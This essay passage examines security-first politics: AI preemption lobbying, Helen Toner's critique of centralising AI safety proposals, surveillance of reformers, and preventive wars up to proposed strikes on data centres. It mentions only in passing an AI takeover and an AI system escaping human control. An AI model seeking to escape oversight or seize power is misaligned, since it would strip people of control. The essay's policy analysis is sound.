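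Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national set of AI rules that overrides state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft House bill from June that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), opponents were still contesting federal attempts to override state laws in late November.

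A single national rulebook is an odd goal for anyone who follows Hayek or Postrel. Fifty states with different laws could discover which rules work, and a bad state law would do less damage than a bad national one. Supporters can reply that companies serving the whole country may have to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. That is a fair point about interstate commerce, but a national rulebook would more clearly help AI companies than encourage experiment. Accelerationist belief is also hard to separate from ordinary business interest or rivalry with China, either of which could produce the same lobbying.

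### Toner's criticism from within AI safety

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, was on OpenAI's board when it fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. In *We’re Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Toner (2025) rejects the common charges that AI safety advocates hate technology or fear all risk. Most of the advocates she knows love technology and like long-odds bets with large payoffs. She thinks Postrel's contrast between dynamism and stasis better explains what bothers their critics. In her view, AI safety is not inherently stasist, but several popular proposals are.

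Her first example is Bostrom's paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis, which she calls her least favourite paper on existential risk. She admits that it is unclear how far he meant to recommend surveillance of everyone in real time. But she thinks many people in AI safety share the paper's underlying assumption that only control from the top can deal with sufficiently dangerous technology. Her other examples are:

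- the belief that it would be safer to have fewer leading AI projects, or only one, because they could coordinate more easily and governments could watch them
- attempts to prevent misuse by keeping the most capable AI in few hands
- a push in 2023 to make companies get a licence before training the most advanced models, which Toner judged unworkable at the time after helping to run two workshops on it
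- the habit of asking people for their "theory of victory", which usually means a single project building human-level AI first and leaves what happens next for later

MIRI's draft treaty, with its fixed limits on computing, came after her essay but fits the description well.

Toner expects the people she criticizes to object that dynamism is no help if everyone is dead or powerless, and she agrees. The open-ended future that dynamists value could end through misuse of AI, an AI takeover, a group of people using AI to seize power, or a gradual surrender of human control. She counts human agency as part of dynamism, so a thriving economy of machines without people would not qualify. This view separates her from e/acc. But she thinks that escaping these dangers by concentrating power would also be a failure.

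When people ask what else could deal with a black ball, she answers that humanity is probably doomed if black balls are real. She suspects that many dangerous inventions are dark grey, meaning that the harm they do depends on the society that receives them. She also complains that safety advocates seldom consider the downsides of their remedies in a world without black balls. That complaint is reasonable, but her first answer is too quick, because if central control had even a modest chance of saving civilization from a black ball, that chance should be weighed against those downsides.

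Toner says she does not really have solutions. She does list some existing ideas that fit Postrel's five rules for a dynamic society:

| Postrel's rule | Policies Toner thinks fit it |
|---|---|
| Let people act on their own knowledge | Transparency, protection for whistleblowers, open models |
| Apply rules to simple units that people can combine in many ways | None suggested |
| Allow credible, lasting and enforceable commitments | Transparency, protection for whistleblowers, outside audits |
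| Protect criticism, competition and feedback | Transparency, protection for whistleblowers, open models |
| Let people create competing sets of more specific rules | Outside audits |

She supports some precautionary obstacles to the open release of the most advanced models, as well as the development of protective technologies. Most of these measures would help people notice errors, but few would let anyone stop a company from training a dangerous model. They therefore depend on early warnings and on someone acting on them.

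### Errors that nobody survives

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom rejected trial and error as a way of handling existential risk because "there is no opportunity to learn from errors". Flying became safe largely because investigators studied crashes and manufacturers changed their designs. Each crash killed the people on one aircraft, but everyone else could use what investigators learned from it. After human extinction, nobody would be left to investigate. The philosopher Robert Goodin had made a similar objection to nuclear power in 1980, arguing that trial and error is suitable only when the errors are likely to be small and people can recognize them quickly.

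We can infer less from past survival than it seems. Suppose 1,000 experiments have gone safely. If each had carried a 0.3% risk of catastrophe, there would still have been a 5% chance that all 1,000 went safely, so the record is only weak evidence against a risk that high. At the same risk, the next 1,000 experiments would have a 95% chance of causing at least one catastrophe.

Dynamists can answer that precaution can also be fatal. A ban on dangerous biological research might prevent the discovery of a vaccine that humanity will need, and some economists argue that slower growth would prolong the most dangerous period. But humanity can recover from most harm caused by excessive caution, however many people it kills. A country that closed its reactors, for example, can build new ones. To match Bostrom's objection, dynamists need cases where the precaution itself could do irreversible harm,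 such as a world state that becomes a permanent tyranny. Creating a world state would then be the kind of experiment that Popper warned against, with no second attempt if it went wrong. This argument is strong against irreversible institutions but much weaker against a temporary pause.

They can also argue that what people learn from small failures protects them against large ones. In 1978 smallpox escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed a medical photographer, Janet Parker. Over the next few years, laboratories around the world destroyed their stocks of the virus or gave them up, until only two official collections remained. Without the Birmingham escape, many more laboratories might still have the virus and be able to cause a large outbreak.

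However, people have to read the warning correctly. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, engineers had found damaged seals on several earlier flights. Managers took the safe returns as evidence that the damage was acceptable. To be useful, a small failure must also have the same cause as the large one. An AI system too weak to escape human control, for example, cannot fully show what a stronger one would do.

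Criticism can sometimes replace a dangerous experiment. Popper liked to say that people can let their theories die in their place. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. In 1954, though, American weapons designers overlooked a reaction in the lithium of a hydrogen bomb, which exploded with about two and a half times the expected force. Open criticism makes such mistakes easier to catch, which is a reason to protect it even where experiments are too dangerous to permit.

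Biologists combined the two approaches in the 1970s. In 1974 a group of leading researchers asked colleagues to pause certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. After a conference at Asilomar, California, the US government issued strict safety rules in 1976, then relaxed them as evidence from contained experiments came in. This worked because researchers could learn about the larger danger from experiments that were safe to run. Dynamists and their opponents disagree about how far researchers can do the same with advanced AI.

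## Dissent, surveillance and moral progress

Another objection to permanent security is that a security regime that lasted forever might preserve the moral errors of the society that built it. Present morality probably contains serious errors that hardly anyone can see. In the past, societies often discovered such errors after a few people defied a law or custom that most of their neighbours supported. The authorities thought some of these people dangerous, and security services tend to watch people like them.

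### Mistakes that nobody has noticed

In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, Williams (2015) gives two reasons to think that liberal Western societies are doing something terribly wrong without knowing it. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of a society share responsibility. He has in mind something comparable to victimizing a million people a year.

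One reason is historical, and applies MacAskill's point about Aristotle and slavery to whole societies. Almost all societies have done terrible things that many of their members thought were right. The Romans considered themselves civilized because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they still crucified people and owned slaves. Williams thinks it would be naive to assume the present generation is the first to get everything right.

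The other reason is that a society can go wrong in many ways. It might be mistaken about animals, abortion, prisons, foreign poverty or its duties to later generations, and on most of these questions it could err in either direction. Suppose that, for each of 15 independent questions, people are 95% confident that they are not catastrophically wrong. They should be only 0.95^15, or about 46%, confident that they are not catastrophically wrong on any of them.

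The figures are illustrative, and the questions are not really independent. If a society's moral views come from the same sound method, they may well all be right, which would raise the 46%. Williams replies that his list is far too short, and that some possible errors exclude each other, such as punishing criminals too harshly and too leniently. He also assumes that moral claims can be objectively true. People who doubt this could still worry that they hold beliefs they would abandon if they knew more.

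Since nobody knows which practice is the catastrophic one, Williams recommends a society that learns quickly and can change its policies when it finds a mistake. His example of what to avoid is the Corwin Amendment, which Congress passed in 1861 to try to prevent the American Civil War. If the states had ratified it, the federal government could never have abolished slavery. The war killed roughly 700,000 people, but Williams thinks that preventing it would not have justified locking in slavery. He argues that even supporters of slavery should have seen this, because they might have been wrong.

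He would, however, consider giving up some privacy to help researchers collect social and psychological data if this sped up moral progress. His argument therefore counts against surveillance only where it makes errors harder to find or correct.

### Why reformers look dangerous

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people who silence an opinion assume they cannot be mistaken. He pointed out that Athens had executed Socrates for impiety and for corrupting the young. Mill also denied that truth always defeats persecution. He wrote that the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Martin Luther, and the authorities put it down each time. In his view, the real advantage of a true opinion is that people keep rediscovering it until circumstances let it survive. A permanent regime with good enough surveillance might prevent those circumstances from ever arising.

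Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) that people extend moral concern to outsiders more readily when they feel safe, and become more hostile to them when they fear disease, violence or competition. This supports both the pursuit of existential security and criticism of it. A government that prevented pandemics and wars could make people more tolerant, but one that justified its powers by constantly reminding them of deadly threats could make them less tolerant.

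### The Underground Railroad

The Underground Railroad was a loose network of people, many of them free Black Americans, who helped enslaved people escape to the northern states and Canada. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 made this much more dangerous. Anyone who helped a fugitive faced up to six months in prison and a fine of $1,000. Accused fugitives could not testify or have a jury, and the federal commissioners who heard their cases earned $10 for sending a person into slavery and $5 for letting them go.

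With cameras on every road and a reliable record of everyone's movements, the authorities could have shut down the Underground Railroad within weeks. The effect on slavery itself is harder to judge. The 1850 census counted only about 1,000 escapes in a year among 3.2 million enslaved people, and even if the true number was several times higher, the Railroad could never have freed most of them. Its political influence was much greater. Frederick Douglass escaped in 1838, in breach of an earlier fugitive law, and described slavery to northerners in his speeches and autobiography. In 1860 South Carolina cited the northern states' refusal to return fugitives as one of its reasons for leaving the Union.

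Enforcement also produced opponents of slavery. In 1854 soldiers marched the fugitive Anthony Burns through Boston to a ship that would take him back to Virginia, and the sight turned many moderate citizens into abolitionists. Perfect enforcement might at first have caused more such scenes. But once enslaved people knew escape was hopeless, few would have tried it, and northerners would have seen few fugitives and heard little from people like Douglass.

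In a 2013 essay, *We Should All Have Something to Hide*, the security engineer Moxie Marlinspike argued that people learn partly from lawbreakers that a law is unnecessary or cruel. He asked how American states could have decided to allow marijuana or same-sex marriage if perfect policing had stopped everyone from using the drug or having a same-sex relationship.

Some reforms succeed without lawbreaking. British campaigners ended their country's slave trade in 1807 largely through petitions, pamphlets and votes in Parliament. Perfect enforcement does the most harm to people who have no vote and no lawful way to be heard, as was the case for enslaved Americans.

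### Acts that nearly everyone condemns

Defenders of preventive policing can answer that Bostrom's system would not have enforced the Fugitive Slave Act. It would suppress only acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, and the Act bitterly divided the country.

How much a consensus test protects reformers depends on the threshold and on whom the majority includes. When Gallup asked Americans in 1958 about marriages between Black and white people, only 4% approved. A rule letting the police prevent whatever 90% of people disapprove of could have been used against such marriages, while a 99% threshold would have protected them by only a few percentage points. A new moral idea usually begins with far less support than 4%, so the test protects reformers only after they have persuaded some of the public. Where part of the population is enslaved or cannot vote, near-unanimity may also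 mean only that the people with power agree.

A better rule would depend on an act's effects. It could allow the police to stop only attempts to kill millions of people, however unpopular other behaviour might be. It is hard to think of a moral reform that requires releasing a pathogen, so this rule would protect the aims of practically every reformer, including those who ran the Underground Railroad.

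The remaining difficulty is finding attackers before they act. People planning mass murder may meet in secret, use false names and hide money, but so did people who helped fugitive slaves. A system that looks for such signs has to examine both, and its recordings would be useful to a slave catcher. Somebody also has to decide which groups might be planning a catastrophe, and governments have usually left such judgements to the security services, with little outside scrutiny.

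### The FBI and Martin Luther King

The best-documented American case is the FBI's campaign against Martin Luther King, which a Senate committee led by Frank Church investigated in 1975 and 1976. The FBI began watching King for national security reasons. It believed that his adviser Stanley Levison was secretly a communist and that the Soviet Union might use the civil rights movement through him. In October 1963 Attorney General Robert Kennedy approved wiretaps on King's home and offices.

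The FBI had no evidence that King himself was a communist. In August 1963 its domestic intelligence division correctly reported that the Communist Party had largely failed to influence Black Americans. The director, J. Edgar Hoover, rejected the report and made the division reverse its conclusion. Within days the division's head, William Sullivan, wrote that his staff had been wrong and that King was the most dangerous Black leader in the country.

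According to the Church Committee, the FBI tried from late 1963 until King's murder in 1968 to destroy him as a civil rights leader. Agents hid microphones in his hotel rooms, passed damaging stories to officials and journalists, and tried to stop universities from honouring him. In 1964 the FBI anonymously sent him a recording and a letter, which he took as an attempt to drive him to suicide. Sullivan told the committee that the FBI had previously used such methods against Soviet agents and "did not differentiate" when using them at home.

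The campaign against King did not stop the Civil Rights Act of 1964 or the Voting Rights Act of 1965. But King already had powerful allies and worldwide fame, and the same treatment might have ruined an unknown organizer.

The public learned about much of the FBI's wider campaign against dissenters through a burglary. In March 1971 eight activists broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and mailed copies of its files to newspapers and members of Congress. About 200 agents searched for the burglars but never caught them. Perfect enforcement of the law against burglary would have prevented this disclosure.

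### Britain's undercover police

Britain's main example is the Special Demonstration Squad, a secret unit of London's Metropolitan Police that spied on political groups from 1968 to 2008. The Week's *A public inquiry is laying bare decades' worth of dubious tactics* reports that 139 officers from this squad and at least one other unit used false identities to watch more than 1,000 groups, most of them on the left. The targets included campaigners against apartheid and for women's liberation. A public inquiry has been examining the operation since 2015.

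The Undercover Policing Inquiry's *Tranche 1 Interim Report* (2023) covers the years up to 1982. It accepts that the police could properly infiltrate groups to prevent terrorism or other serious crime, or to deal with a real threat to the state. Only three of the groups the squad infiltrated in this period met that standard. One was Provisional Sinn Féin, and the inquiry has kept the names of the other two secret.

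The squad's stated purpose was to help the police control demonstrations. Investigators recovered about 2,600 of its reports from between April 1975 and May 1978, and sorted them by subject:

| Subject | Reports |
|---|---|
| The identity and lives of individuals | 1,400 |
| Meetings and activities of groups, including coming events that might affect public order | 1,200 |
| Coming events that might affect public order (included in the 1,200) | 200 |

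On these figures, about 8% of the reports served the stated purpose. The true share was probably a little higher, because the surviving copies understate the reporting on public order. The squad helped the police prepare for demonstrations, but the inquiry's chair, Sir John Mitting, concluded that the end did not justify the means.

Much of the remaining reporting was about "subversion". The official definition covered any person or organization whose purpose was to undermine or overthrow the established democratic order, and officials applied it even to law-abiding groups with long-term revolutionary aims. Barry Moss, a former manager of the squad, testified that if the Security Service (MI5) called something subversive, his colleagues accepted that. In 1980 a Home Office official, David Heaton, asked how the police could justify investigating lawful activity. The Home Office did not answer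 until 1984, when it confirmed that lawful groups could count as subversive. Yet in 1972, according to the Cabinet Secretary's summary, the Security Service itself considered these groups troublesome but not an organized conspiracy against the state.

Mitting found that most of the squad's officers worked conscientiously and believed that what they did was lawful. The Home Office renewed the squad's authority and funding every year, but neither its officials nor senior police officers appear to have considered whether so much intrusion was justified. He thought the squad would have been closed quickly if the public had known its methods.

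The Justice Gap's *The uncertain future of the Spycops inquiry* describes an internal police report from about 2014 or 2015 that recorded 24 allegations of sexual relationships against 19 undercover officers. One officer, who spied on an animal rights group and the Socialist Workers Party from 1998 to 2005, denied any such relationship to police investigators in 2013 and to the inquiry in 2022. He admitted one only in July 2026, after a member of the public came forward. If Williams is right that the treatment of animals may be one of the present's great wrongs, some of the people this officer deceived were working on the kind of moral error that society needs to find.

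The inquiry has finished hearing open evidence about the squad but has yet to examine a second unit. Police Spies Out of Lives, a group that represents women deceived by the officers, expects a final report in 2027. In July 2026 the Home Office opened a consultation, *Future of the Undercover Policing Inquiry* (2026), on how the remaining work should be done. Camden New Journal's *Campaigners fear ‘spy cops’ inquiry may be shut down* reports that one question is whether looking at more recent policing would cause "unnecessary delay". In Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance's *Spycops Survivors' Damning Report on State's Bid to Stop Inquiry* (2026), people who took part in the inquiry call the consultation rigged. They boycotted its questionnaire and published their own report.

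To its credit, an open society did investigate its secret police. But the first findings came more than forty years after the events, and the government that authorized the squad can still set the inquiry's scope.

### How people behave when they feel watched

These histories show what security services did to reformers, but not how many people kept quiet because they feared being watched. Researchers call this self-censorship a chilling effect. In June 2013, Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic the US National Security Agency was monitoring. To look for a chilling effect, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as "car bomb" and "Taliban", before and after the disclosures (The Washington Times, 2016). Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016) reports that traffic fell by nearly 30%, and by more for the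 topics that survey respondents considered most sensitive.

Reading about the Taliban is legal and useful to any voter with an opinion on the war in Afghanistan, so the drop matters even if none of the readers were dissidents. But other events also affect interest in terrorism. The Boston Marathon bombing, for example, took place two months before the disclosures and may have raised the earlier figures.

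An experiment by the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff, also from 2016, came closer to measuring dissent. She showed 255 people an invented Facebook post about American air strikes and reminded some of them that the government might be monitoring what they did online. Among those reminded, people who thought the monitoring was justified became less willing to give an opinion if they believed that most Americans disagreed with them. This suggests that public support would not make surveillance harmless. In a 2025 book, also called *Chilling Effects*, Penney argues that surveillance makes people conform to what they think others expect, as well as making them fear punishment.

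The effects of surveillance can also outlast it. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) studies the Stasi, the East German secret police, whose unofficial informers made up about 1% of the population in the 1980s. Places with many informers may have differed from others to begin with, so the study compares counties on either side of the borders between Stasi districts. The district offices differed in how heavily they recruited, while most other policies came from the central government and were the same on both sides.

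After reunification, people from the more heavily spied-on counties trusted strangers less. A one-standard-deviation increase in informer density, equal to more than a third of the average, lowered trust by 0.1 standard deviations and monthly income by €84, and raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. People there were also less interested in politics and less inclined to vote, which is the result most relevant to reform.

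Stasi informers had a fairly small effect on trust, and cameras may not have the same effect. The informers were colleagues, neighbours and friends, so East Germans had good reason to be wary of each other. Automated surveillance of everyone might not make people suspicious of their neighbours, but it could still make them afraid to organize.

Facial recognition in China is closer to the technology that a preventive police force would use. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines records of government purchases with data on protests and other unrest. According to ScienceBlog, the data covered 9,267 incidents from 2014 to 2020 and nearly three million contracts. Local authorities bought more facial recognition after unrest. To test whether the technology reduced later unrest, the researchers used changes in the weather, which affect protest for reasons unrelated to politics.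 Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest where police had already bought more of the technology. AI bought by other government agencies made no such difference, which suggests that policing was the cause. Beraja and colleagues do not think that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

Research has found that police forces with more facial recognition hired fewer new staff and moved towards skilled desk jobs. This could matter a great deal in a crisis, because a government that relies on machines needs fewer people to obey its orders, and so fewer people are in a position to refuse them. In October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig despite decades of Stasi surveillance, and the security forces did not fire on them.

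The American, East German and Chinese governments were all watching for much more than mass murder, so the studies cannot show how people would behave under a system that recorded only attempts to build weapons. Such a system might have little effect on dissent if everyone trusted its limits. But ordinary people could not inspect it, and Stoycheff's participants changed their behaviour after a mere reminder, so the limits would have to be believable as well as real. National governments are still working out rules for much simpler systems. The British Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), which responds to a consultation on police facial recognition, came out only in November.

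### When strong states help reformers

Governments have done much for moral progress that the history of surveillance leaves out. The Royal Navy freed about 150,000 people from slave ships in the 19th century, and the Union army made abolition possible in the American South. In 1957 federal troops escorted Black pupils into a school in Little Rock, Arkansas. While the FBI was persecuting King, it was also infiltrating the Ku Klux Klan, which was murdering civil rights workers. Without a government strong enough to stop the Klan, many more reformers would have died.

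A world state could similarly protect a minority from a cruel national government. But the states in these examples were acting on moral views that some of their citizens had persuaded them to adopt. The British government protected the slave trade for well over a century before sending the navy to suppress it. A powerful state can spread a moral improvement quickly once its rulers accept it, but reformers still need enough freedom to persuade them.

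The famous cases are also a biased sample. People remember King and Douglass because they were right, and forget the many watched groups whose ideas were foolish or vicious. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, killed at least 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The police had been slow to investigate it, partly because they were wary of interfering with a religion. Knowing only that a group was small and secretive and held beliefs most people found alarming, nobody could have told whether it was more like Aum or the Underground Railroad. This weakens any claim that watched minorities are usually right, but the argument from moral progress depends only on a few of them being right about something important, and on nobody being able to reliably identify them in advance.

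The most serious reply is that an extinct society makes no moral progress. Williams accepts something close to this. He rejects the idea that people could avoid wrongdoing by doing as little as possible, or even by letting humanity die out, because they would then fail in every duty to make the world better.

As a rough comparison, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point over a century would save 80 million of the eight billion people now alive, in expectation. Leaving one error of the size Williams describes uncorrected for that century would harm 100 million. If the security regime had a 20% chance of preserving such an error, it would harm 20 million people in expectation and would still look worthwhile on these figures alone. If it cut the risk of extinction by only a tenth of a point, it would save 8 million in expectation and would no longer look worthwhile.

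Counting future people raises the stakes of both extinction and a permanent regime. Extinction would prevent all of their lives, while a permanent regime might make them live with a moral error, or suffer from it, for as long as the regime lasted. Reformers would have a chance to correct the error only if they were free to organize and people could still change the regime.

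## How the pursuit of absolute security can cause arms races and war

Surveillance mainly threatens a government's own people, but a government's attempts to make itself safe from other states threaten people abroad, who may have armies of their own. Critics argue that if a powerful state made existential security its overriding goal, its rivals might arm against it, or it might attack them before they became dangerous.

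### The security dilemma

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" for a problem that arises because states have no authority above them. A state that fears attack buys weapons. Its neighbours cannot be sure the weapons are only for defence, so they buy more too, which gives the first state more reason to be afraid. This can happen even if every state only wants to be left alone.

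Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A fortress reassures neighbours because it cannot move, but a missile shield may alarm them. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 nuclear missiles, and one builds a shield that can stop 100. The shield is almost useless against a full attack. But if its owner struck first and destroyed 90% of the other country's missiles, the shield could stop the remaining 100. The other country therefore has a reason to build more missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences by treaty in 1972, partly to avoid such a race. The United States withdrew in 2002, and in 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to American defences.

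Henry Kissinger, later the US secretary of state, wrote in *A World Restored* (1957) that one power's desire for absolute security means "absolute insecurity for all the others". A state is completely safe from its rivals only if they cannot hurt it, and rivals that cannot hurt it cannot deter it either. Two countries can both gain more modest kinds of security, for example by moving their troops back from the border. But a state that tried to achieve existential security alone might not feel safe until its rivals were helpless.

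The security dilemma does not explain every arms race. Hitler wanted conquest, and British restraint in the 1930s encouraged him. Jervis recognized that threats can provoke a frightened state and concessions can embolden an aggressive one, so a government that misjudges its rival may cause a war with either policy.

### Fighting now for fear of later

The security dilemma depends on uncertainty about what other states want. Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that war can break out even between states that understand each other perfectly, if one is losing power and the other cannot commit itself to keeping its promises.

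Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1. The declining state has a 0.7 chance of winning a war now, but will have only a 0.4 chance later, once its rival has grown. War costs each side 0.1. Fighting now is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to the declining state and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to the rival, so both would gain from a settlement that gave the declining state between 0.6 and 0.8. But once the rival has grown, it could get 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 by fighting, and it would break any agreement that left it with less. The declining state could therefore keep at most 0.5 under a settlement, so it attacks now to get 0.6.

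This calculation leaves out the declining state's benefits while it waits. If the state could keep the whole prize until the rival caught up, and that period accounted for a fifth of the prize's total value, waiting would be worth 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, the same as war. Fearon's full model includes these benefits, but in it the rival also drives the hardest bargain it can once it is stronger. The declining state would then get only 0.3 later, and the waiting period would have to account for about 43% of the total value to prevent a war.

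The declining state in this model fears the peace it will have to accept, rather than an attack by its rival. Fearon gives the example of Germany in 1914, whose leaders ran a serious risk of war partly because Russia's army was growing. Russia might have promised not to use its new strength against Austria-Hungary in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon does not think this fear caused the war on its own, since German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Robert Powell traces both preventive wars and pre-emptive attacks by states that gain from striking first to the same cause, a large and rapid shift in power that is about to happen.

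A security-first view could make preventive war more tempting. If leaders believe that a rival's new technology will destroy their country or rule it forever, they will value peace after the rival's rise at close to zero. In the example, the declining state would then gain by attacking even if it lost almost 0.7 from the war instead of 0.1.

### Russell's threat

The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for opposing the First World War, wanted to use the American monopoly on the atomic bomb to bring the bomb under international control. Lippincott, in *Russell's leviathan* (1990), lists seven public statements between September 1945 and January 1948 in which Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union into giving up nuclear weapons. If the threat failed, the United States would have to carry it out. In a 1959 BBC interview, Russell said he had expected the Soviet government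 to give way, but agreed that nobody should make such a threat unless prepared to fight.

Russell had believed since 1916 that only a world authority with overwhelming force could keep the peace, an idea that, according to Lippincott, he had taken from Hobbes. He expected that a single dominant country would have to set up this authority. After 1945 the United States was such a country, but it would not stay dominant for long.

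The situation was close to the one in Fearon's model, yet the United States did not attack. War would have brought heavy losses. The United States had only about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and the nuclear war that Russell feared has not happened. He later became a leading campaigner for nuclear disarmament.

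A defender of Russell's original position could say that the world has been lucky to avoid nuclear war. Even if the chance of one had been 1% a year, the world would have had a 46% chance of avoiding it for the 77 years since the Soviet test. But a war in 1948 would certainly have killed a great many people, and an American victory might not have led to the impartial world authority that Russell wanted.

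### Osirak and the invasion of Iraq

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built nuclear reactor near Baghdad, before it started operating. Israel's government believed Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for bombs. Iraq never built a bomb, and many people have cited the raid as a preventive attack that worked.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources, reached a less favourable conclusion. Before the raid, Iraq was exploring technology that might have given it the option of building a bomb, but its efforts lacked direction and firm political backing. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein began a secret and much better-funded programme to enrich uranium. Osirak was also poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear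 scientist who defected, said that the programme grew from 400 people to 7,000 after the raid, but other claims he made about Iraq's weapons proved unreliable.

Saddam might have started a serious weapons programme even without the raid, and the raid did remove one possible source of plutonium. But it probably did not end the danger for long. By 1991 Iraq may have been only a few years from a bomb. The Gulf War interrupted the programme, and United Nations inspectors then dismantled it.

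Fear of a nuclear Iraq returned after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind reported that when Vice President Dick Cheney was told of a possible link between Pakistani nuclear scientists and al-Qaeda, he replied that if there was a 1% chance of this, the government had to "treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". Suskind argued that the same thinking lay behind the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

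The doctrine makes sense for cheap precautions such as guarding nuclear material. As a rule for starting wars, it leaves out the lives and money lost in a war and the other dangers a war creates. If a country treated 100 such threats as certain, it would fight 100 wars to stop, on average, one real threat. In Iraq, international inspections also offered a good way to learn more. Inspectors had been back in the country since November 2002, and in early March 2003 they reported finding no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded two weeks later. American investigators eventually concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991. Well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the violence after the invasion.

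### The war on Iran

In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. On 28 February 2026 the two countries attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

President Trump said the aim of the US operation against Iran was "eliminating imminent threats from the Iranian regime" (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces ‘massive and ongoing operation’ against Iran*, 2026). He said that Iran had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme and was developing missiles that could soon reach the United States. He also urged Iranians to overthrow their government. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks*, notes that Trump gave no evidence of a weapons effort, and that satellite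 images showed some cleaning up at the bombed sites but no sign that Iran had restarted the most sensitive work. Rafael Grossi, who heads the International Atomic Energy Agency, said his inspectors saw no structured programme to make nuclear weapons.

American and Iranian negotiators had met in Geneva two days before the attack, and the Omani foreign minister, who was mediating, thought a deal was within reach. According to an official who spoke to Davenport's magazine, Iran had offered to pause enrichment, limit it afterwards to what its reactors needed, and accept monitoring. American officials replied that Iran was not serious, because it would not give up enrichment or discuss its missiles. One said that the world could not live with an Iran able to make 100 missiles a month. The two governments described the war as pre-emptive, but on the public evidence it was preventive, because this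 was a fear of what Iran might do later with a larger arsenal.

Al-Shalchi (2026), in *After 6 months of war, Iran's battered regime remains entrenched*, reports that the war wiped out Iran's small air force and nearly all of its navy, and damaged its missile and drone programmes. But the regime survived and took a harder line. Estimates of deaths in Iran range from about 3,400 to more than 7,600. After a ceasefire in April, the US and Iran drew up a memorandum in June. Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reports that it required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium. Fighting resumed in July, and the memorandum expired in August with no permanent deal.

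The effect on Iran's ability to build a bomb is less clear. Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. With further enrichment, this could be enough for as many as ten bombs. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that the IAEA has been unable to check this stock since June 2025. Iran has told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit it on the day the 2025 bombing began but had to cancel. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. In November 2026 Iran said it could not discuss monitoring while the United States was threatening to attack.

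The bombing therefore destroyed equipment but made it much harder for anyone to know what Iran still has. There is no public evidence that Iran has since decided to build a bomb, but it is too early to say that it won't, since the full extent of Iraq's secret programme became known only a decade after the raid on Osirak.

### Striking data centres

Some existential risk researchers have argued that a state might need to attack another to prevent a catastrophe. In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom advised staying ready to take pre-emptive action as a last resort. He described a scenario in which a tiny machine can build almost anything, including self-copying devices able to destroy the biosphere, and most countries agree to regulate it but a few refuse. Bostrom thought the others should first try persuasion and then use force if necessary, because the holdouts would endanger everyone.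 He limited this to cases where doing nothing would probably lead to existential catastrophe, and said the attackers should use no more force than they needed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made a similar proposal for AI in *Time* magazine in 2023. He called for an international ban on large training runs and said that governments should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even if its owner had not joined the agreement. He expected superhuman AI to kill everyone, so he thought nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent such training runs. MIRI's later draft treaty also allows force as a last resort.

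Even someone who agrees that AI could cause extinction has to compare the danger that bombing a data centre would remove with the danger it would create. Suppose that bombing one in a nuclear-armed country has a 1% chance of starting a war that kills five billion people, which amounts to 50 million expected deaths. With eight billion people now alive, the strike would have to cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.6 percentage points to save more lives than that in expectation. A strike that removed a 10% risk would easily do so, but one that delayed a single project for a few months while others continued might not.

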